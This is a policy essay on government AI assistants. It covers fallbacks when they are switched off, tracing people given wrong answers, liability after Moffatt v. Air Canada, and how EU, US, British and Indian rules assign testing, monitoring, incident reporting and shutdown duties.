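### What people use while the assistant is off

An experimental chatbot is easy to withdraw. The Bank of England reserves the right in its *ChatBoE terms of use* to remove its chatbot at any time without notice, and the public can still read the web pages the chatbot draws on. GOV.UK Chat is in a similar position for now, but DSIT lists less reliance on "traditional channels" among its benefits. The assistant will be harder to switch off the more it reduces that reliance.

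Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 questions a day, and a tenth of them would become phone calls if it went offline. If each staff member can take 50 calls a day, the government would need 200 people to handle the extra 10,000 calls. If it has already moved those people to other jobs, it can't get them back immediately, and new staff need training. Canada's tax agency has already cut its phone staff, so it would find a sudden return to phone calls much harder to handle.

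The alternatives fail in different ways.

| Fallback | What it can cover | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Complicated or urgent questions | Too few trained staff, or staff who look up answers in the same assistant |
| Paper forms | People without internet access, and claims with deadlines | Offices that no longer print or process the forms |
| Field officers | Local problems, such as an unfamiliar crop disease | Too many farmers per officer |
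| Second model | Large numbers of simple questions | The same errors as the first model, or the same faulty source page |

A second model can take over faster than new staff can. It needs its own prompt and tests, and regular use. To protect people from an error in the source index, it would also have to answer from a copy of the index made before the error.

Switching off the whole assistant may increase the number of wrong answers. Suppose a fault makes 2 per cent of the assistant's 100,000 daily answers wrong, and the call centre gets 10 per cent of questions wrong. If everyone could phone instead, wrong answers would rise from 2,000 to 10,000 a day. When the fault affects a single subject, the operator can block that subject, send people to the official page and leave the rest of the service running. If the fault is spread across many subjects, or if a few of the errors could kill someone,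 comparing totals is no longer a good guide.

An operator could test its fallback plan by switching the assistant off in one district for a day, with notice, and measuring how many people got help elsewhere. For example, a plan that relies on 200 call handlers is inadequate if only 40 of them still know the rules.

### Finding the people who were misled

Rolling back a faulty assistant helps only the people who ask it something afterwards. To repair earlier harm, the operator has to know who received the bad advice. The Australian government could repay Robodebt's victims because their debts were on file in their own names, and patients given wrong QRISK2 heart-risk scores could be traced through their medical records. An assistant's operator may have only the text of a conversation, with no name attached.

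GOV.UK Chat requires people to sign in. According to DSIT's October 2025 privacy notice for the service, a code linked to the sign-in groups each person's questions together. GDS keeps these logs for 12 months, even if someone clears the history on their phone, so it could trace people during that time.

1. Staff use the record of system versions to establish when the fault began and ended.
2. They search the answers from that period for the wrong rule. Since the assistant may have worded it in hundreds of ways, they would probably need a language model to help.
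3. The app sends a correction to the accounts that received the wrong answer, without showing staff the users' names.
4. The department responsible for the benefit accepts late claims from these people and cancels any penalties that the answer caused.

Suppose the fault misled 18,000 people, and the search finds 90 per cent of them along with 5,000 people whose answers were fine. The app would send 21,200 messages, 16,200 of them to people who had been misled. The 5,000 unnecessary corrections are a minor drawback, provided the messages explain clearly what was wrong.

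A correction can reveal something private. The privacy notice suggests that people who share a device may want to clear their history. If someone asked how to get help after leaving a violent partner, a notification that named the subject could put them in danger. The app could instead show a neutral message and reveal the correction only after the person signs in.

Tracing is much harder if the service doesn't know who its users are. America.gov requires no account, so the government has no reliable way to contact users later. A farm helpline could keep callers' numbers, though several people may share a phone. For anonymous services, the operator can publish a correction and the department can accept late claims on that subject from everybody. This is also fairer to people who heard the wrong rule from a neighbour and never used the assistant.

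Users may also need their own proof of what the assistant told them. According to *About GOV.UK Chat*, people who clear their chats lose access to their earlier questions and answers. The operator would still have a copy, but a user who needed it for a dispute would have to ask for it. Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries* tells tax advisers that they would need screenshots to document the chatbot's answers, but few worried parents would think to take one. An operator could solve this by letting users download a dated transcript that includes the system version.

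### Whether people may rely on official AI advice

In the best-known case about a chatbot's mistake, the deciding evidence was a screenshot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights to Toronto. The chatbot advised that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

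In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling from the Canadian province of British Columbia, Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
- Air Canada had been negligent in making it.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt had lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether a chatbot or an ordinary page provides it. Air Canada also noted that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know which part of the website to trust and should not have to check one part against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages,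 or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

This reasoning seems to apply to government assistants, many of which also link to their sources. DSIT's October 2025 terms for GOV.UK Chat make users responsible for checking its answers. If a court followed the Canadian tribunal, a link to the right page would not necessarily excuse a wrong answer. But the tribunal based Air Canada's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and the airline never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A government that offers free information under a clear disclaimer has a stronger defence.

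Governments also have a defence that companies lack, because officials can't change the law by misdescribing it. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder who had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. A Navy employee told him the limit under an old rule. Richmond relied on that answer, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments. The court held that bad advice could not entitle anyone to public money that Congress had not authorised. An assistant that retrieves last year's earnings limit could easily cause the same loss.

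English courts are somewhat more willing to hold a public body to a clear assurance, but generally not if that would require it to break a statute. The main argument for these limits is that taxpayers should not have to fund a benefit for people whom the law excludes just because a machine or an official made a mistake. Large payouts might also lead operators to make their assistants too cautious to be useful.

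On the other side, the operator chose to offer the advice and can find errors far more easily than a user can. If users bear all the losses, the operator has less financial reason to look for faults. Losses also hurt people on low incomes most, and they are the least able to pay for a second opinion. A government could compromise by refusing to pay a benefit to someone who doesn't qualify, while cancelling penalties and covering costs that the person reasonably incurred because of the answer.

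The argument about taxpayers is much weaker when the assistant wrongly tells people they are ineligible. A parent who was always eligible is only asking for money that the law already provided. A social security official wrongly told Ann Hansen that she did not qualify for a benefit, and she left without filing a written claim. In 1981 the Supreme Court still refused to make the government pay for the period she lost. Congress changed the law in 1989, so the agency can now backdate such claims. A government that wants people to rely on an assistant could pass a similar rule for the assistant's answers and accept the operator's logs as proof.

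## What the law requires of public bodies that run such systems

Compensation rules help people only after an assistant has misled them. The law can also require an operator to prevent harm by testing and monitoring the assistant, reporting serious faults and keeping a way to switch it off. The European Union, the United States, Britain and India approach these duties differently, but in all four the duties are weakest for an assistant that only gives information.

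| | Assistant that explains benefit rules | Tool that assesses a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Users must know that they are dealing with AI | All four duties, but not before 2 December 2027 |
| United States (federal) | Testing, monitoring and a duty to stop, if the agency classes the use as high-impact | The same, and the agency would struggle to avoid that classification |
| Britain | A public record of how the tool works | The same record, with more exposure to equality and data protection law |
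| India | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines |

### Explaining a rule or assessing a claim

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include public authorities' use of AI to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. They also include the use of AI to rank emergency calls or triage emergency patients.

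Suppose a benefits agency runs two systems. The first is a chatbot that answers questions about childcare support from official guidance. A parent asks about the income limit, and the chatbot gives last year's figure. The second compares the parent's payslips with the same outdated figure and sends a caseworker a recommendation to refuse the claim.

The second system is high-risk because it evaluates eligibility. The first only explains a rule and, on a plain reading, is not on the list. But the same mistake by either system could cost the parent the same amount.

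Many real conversations fall between the two. For example, a parent may enter the family's income and ask whether they qualify, and the chatbot may say no. Under the Act, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as described in its provider's instructions, publicity and technical documents. An agency could argue that its chatbot is a general information service and therefore not high-risk. A regulator could reply that a chatbot built to answer personal questions about eligibility is evaluating eligibility. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, but they are not binding.

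A listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only sorts the documents in a claim file. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26, might not have counted as AI.

### What European operators will have to do

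The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. A government that builds an assistant on a purchased model and runs it under its own name would usually be both, so it could not leave testing a high-risk assistant to the company that trained the model.

- **Testing:** the provider must test the system before release against measures and thresholds that it set in advance.
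- **Monitoring:** the deployer must watch how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.
- **Incidents:** the provider must normally report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.
- **Switching off:** the provider must give human supervisors a stop button or something similar. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator.

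Six months of logs would not cover many errors that people discover late. The definition of a serious incident also fits welfare poorly. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but an error that cost 10,000 parents a modest payment each might not qualify.

A public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a system from the high-risk list. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this could harm, how staff will supervise the system, and how it will handle complaints. It sends the results to the regulator but does not need the regulator's approval.

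None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, says the duties for AI in regulated products are delayed by 12 months, which moves the deadline for medical devices to August 2028.

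Systems already in use may have even longer to comply. The transitional rules passed in 2024 give public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems into compliance if they were using them before the start date, unless the systems' design changes significantly first. A government that launched a claims tool in November 2027, a month before the start date, could therefore gain more than two and a half years.

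The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It covers a chatbot that explains benefits, but not the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments to the Act also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could help operators that want to test voluntarily whether a minority gets worse answers.

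### American rules on high-impact AI

In the United States, the main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and operate. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, applies to "high-impact" AI. According to the software company FairNow, an AI system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that can materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to critical government services.

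For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The memo also requires them to monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply until it does. Unlike the EU's rules, the memo sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents.

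An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. Small, short pilots are exempt. FAS, an American science policy organisation, calls this a "more flexible, agency-driven model" than the Biden administration's rules, which the memo replaced.

The memo appears to still be in force. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report individually each use that meets the memo's definition of high-impact, and PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21* described the memo in May 2026 as the current framework. In September the president ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub* notes that the order preserves the existing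 statutory definition, so the new name should not change which systems the rules cover.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs America.gov, is a federal agency and must follow the memo, but it is less clear whether the rules apply to the site's assistant. Suppose a veteran asks the assistant whether an injury qualifies for compensation, gets a wrong "no" and never applies. The answer is the principal basis for the veteran's decision, but the agency that pays compensation makes no decision. If "decisions" means only the government's decisions, GSA can treat the assistant as ordinary AI and skip the required tests.

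It will be harder to argue that the assistant isn't high-impact once people can complete applications on the site, because the memo requires agencies to presume that applying for critical federal services and benefits is a high-impact use. The assistant's health answers also weaken that argument, because the definition of high-impact includes safety. GSA's own officials classify the assistant, so they could decide that it doesn't need the tests.

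A separate order from July 2025 applies to every language model the government buys, whether or not its use is high-impact. Greenberg Traurig summarises its two principles as "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The neutrality rule forbids developers to build partisan judgments into a model's answers without the user's knowledge. The rule does much more to protect the government from a biased supplier than to protect the public from an official who adds a partisan line to the system prompt.

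### What the America.gov order requires

The executive order that President Trump signed at the launch of America.gov on 29 September 2026 is mainly about moving services into the site and signing people in. It requires the General Services Administration to make Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, the way to sign in to America.gov, and every agency to finish connecting its services to Login.gov (Bureaucracy Times, *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't*, 2026).

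One section of the order promises that the AI used with the portal will be accurate, reliable and transparent. Neither Bureaucracy Times nor Greenberg Traurig describes any provision in the order that sets an accuracy target, requires tests or tells GSA when to switch the assistant off. OMB could still require testing, or declare the assistant high-impact, in its instructions for carrying out the order, which it must issue within 90 days of the signing, by 28 December.

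The rules for signing in are far more precise. OMB's director issued them in August in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026). According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, agencies had 60 days to report which of their public websites require people to sign in, and have 240 days to assess the risks of how they verify identity. They must then deploy Login.gov within one or two years, depending on the service.

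By late April 2027, an agency must have assessed the risk that the wrong person signs in. No comparable deadline applies to assessing the risk that the system gives a legitimate user a wrong answer.

Requiring users to sign in would make misled users easier to trace, but it could discourage people from asking about private matters. The order states that unified access will not create a central federal system of records about the public. Bureaucracy Times objects that the order does not specify what logs a shared sign-in would create. An operator that wanted to trace misled users would first need a clear answer.

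### Britain's transparency records and health rules

Britain has no general AI law, but its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers chatbots more directly than the EU's high-risk list does. Government departments must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. GOV.UK Chat meets the second condition whether or not it evaluates anyone's eligibility.

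The technology department published its record of GOV.UK Chat in October 2025, five months before the assistant launched in the app. The record named the models, gave the size of the source index and described how the parts worked together. But Amazon's cloud service has since retired the language model listed there, so that version of the record probably no longer describes the live system.

The standard is government policy, not a statute. A record should describe a tool's tests, risks and human oversight, but an operator can comply even if the test results it publishes are poor. The standard does not require operators to reach a given accuracy, report incidents or switch the tool off. Compliance was slow at first. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January.

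Equality law can also require a public body to check its system for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret, but the court held that the force still had a duty to check. By the same reasoning, a government department should find out whether its assistant gives worse answers to some ethnic groups or to disabled people, even if the supplier won't explain how it trained the model. This duty would not protect people from an assistant that misleads all groups equally.

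Health software has the strictest rules. Software with a medical purpose, such as assessing a patient's symptoms, can count as a medical device. Its manufacturer then has to monitor it and report serious incidents to the regulator, the MHRA, usually within 15 days, or within ten for a death. NHS bodies that introduce health software must also appoint a clinician responsible for its safety and keep a record of known hazards. A triage tool in the NHS App would probably come under both sets of rules, whereas GOV.UK Chat does not.

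The regulator, the MHRA, can act quickly to stop a faulty device, but only once someone has detected the fault. The supplier of the QRISK2 calculator disabled it in 2016 only when the MHRA told it to, and by then the calculator had been faulty for years. Under the rules in force since 2002, manufacturers have been able to certify much low-risk software themselves, without an outside test.

### India's voluntary guidelines

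India's electronics and technology ministry published national AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They set out seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and conclude that existing laws are enough for now. They propose a national database of AI incidents and encourage organisations to reduce risks and handle complaints, but most of these measures are voluntary.

There appear to be no binding safety rules specific to Bharat-VISTAAR. The guidelines do not require the agriculture ministry to publish an accuracy test, count wrong pesticide doses or prepare a fallback telephone service. The incident database would help only if someone noticed and reported an error. Responsibility is divided among the central government, the states and research institutes.

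Data protection law will add some duties when the main obligations under a 2023 act take effect in May 2027. The government can then require organisations that handle large volumes of personal data to undergo regular audits and check that their algorithms don't threaten people's rights. A farm service with millions of registered users could therefore face an outside audit. But the audit would mainly cover personal data, so it could miss errors such as a wrong sowing date, which need not involve any misuse of that data.

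### Who checks the operator

In every one of these systems, the operator does most of the checking itself.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Provider assesses most listed high-risk uses itself | National regulators, which can demand documents and order a withdrawal |
| United States | Agency classifies and tests its own system | OMB, inspectors general, Congress |
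| Britain | Department tests the tool and writes its own record | National Audit Office, Parliament, courts, and the MHRA for medical devices |
| India | Operator decides what to test | Comptroller and Auditor General, Parliament, courts |

The European regulators will have the strongest powers over high-risk systems. People will be able to complain to them, and to ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on such a system. But each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

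In Britain, the Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat and is also responsible for the transparency standard that applies to it. The people who write the rules therefore understand the technology, but they also have an interest in the product's success. In American agencies, the chief AI officer has a similar conflict of interest, because the job includes both promoting AI and deciding whether to waive safety requirements.

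Courts can act on an error repeated in advice to many people only if someone who knows about it can sue. Private individuals generally cannot enforce White House memoranda or executive orders, so an American who received a wrong answer could not sue merely because GSA had skipped a test they required.

Auditors can test a public service without waiting for a victim to complain. They found faults in American tax offices and Canadian tax helplines by asking their own questions, and needed no special AI law to do so. They can test an AI assistant the same way, but they usually publish their results months later and can seldom order a service to stop. They also need access to the system itself, since officials may mislead them, as one official misled Australia's Ombudsman about Robodebt. The Royal Commission into that scheme recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions,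 but if that body looked only at decisions, it would not cover a chatbot's advice.

### Whether scale triggers any duty

The European list of high-risk AI uses is based on what a system does, not on how many people use it. A city's tool for assessing benefit claims will therefore be high-risk, while a national chatbot that answers eligibility questions may not be, even though the chatbot could harm far more people. If the city's tool assesses 500 claims a year and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, it harms up to 25 people. If the chatbot answers questions from ten million people, wrongly tells 0.1 per cent of them that they don't qualify, and half of those give up, it harms 5,000.

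Before adding a use to the list, the European Commission must consider how widely people use the system, how many it could harm, whether they can realistically opt out and how easily anyone can reverse the result. These factors are very similar to the reasons for treating a population's default adviser differently. But they guide the Commission's choice and don't affect an operator until the Commission acts.

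The EU also requires suppliers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can consider the number of users when it designates others. These evaluations and reports could reveal a fault in the model behind a government assistant, but not an outdated page in the operator's source index.

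American rules use scale mainly to decide which services must join the portal. The America.gov order requires agencies to connect services with more than 100,000 annual users, with a few exceptions, but passing that threshold does not create a duty to test the assistant's answers about a service. Under M-25-21, a small pilot is exempt from the high-impact rules and loses the exemption as it grows, but an ordinary information service does not become high-impact by gaining users.

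British medical device rules come closest to taking into account how many people a failure affects. A manufacturer has two days, instead of the usual 15, to report an incident that is a serious threat to public health. The two-day limit would probably apply if thousands of patients with chest pain suddenly got advice to wait from a triage model. No similar rule applies if thousands of parents get advice from an assistant not to claim a benefit.

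### Whether stricter duties would delay useful services

Governments have a reasonable case against adding more duties. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia, one of its officials, said agencies were falling behind on AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Vought adds that poor digital services waste people's time or even keep them from getting critical services, and push them towards phone calls, office visits and paper forms, which cost more and are often less secure.

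Delaying the launch of an assistant can leave many people with wrong answers. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask a question that phone staff get wrong 10 per cent of the time and an assistant would get wrong 4 per cent of the time. Without the assistant, 600 more people a day are misled. If a legal requirement for extra testing delayed the launch by 90 days, that would add up to 54,000 people. To offset this, the testing would have to prevent, for example, a fault that would mislead 500 people a day for 108 days.

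Fixed costs are also harder to justify for small groups. If a government must commission a separate expert test for each language, it may launch the service in only the two most widely spoken languages and leave speakers of the others with nothing. Farmers who have no other adviser could lose more from having no service than from having an imperfect one.

The main reply is that an operator can't know the assistant's error rate is 4 per cent until it has tested the assistant. If the true rate were 15 per cent, the same 90-day delay would save 45,000 people from a wrong answer. The Government Digital Service delayed the launch of GOV.UK Chat because of the quality of its answers and spent a couple of years improving it, although no AI law obliged it to.

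The four duties also differ in how much time they take. A long impact assessment can delay a launch, but a duty to report serious incidents applies only when one occurs. An operator can build an off switch while developing the rest of the service and monitor answers after launch. It could also release the assistant to a small share of users while testing continues, so that some people benefit in the meantime. For a language with few speakers, it could start with a few well-tested subjects and pass other questions to a person.

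Legislators are to blame for some delays. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late. An operator facing a vague requirement may spend months on legal advice and learn little about its assistant's errors. A requirement to ask the assistant 5,000 known questions before each change and publish the results would be easier to follow and would reveal more about the answers people receive.
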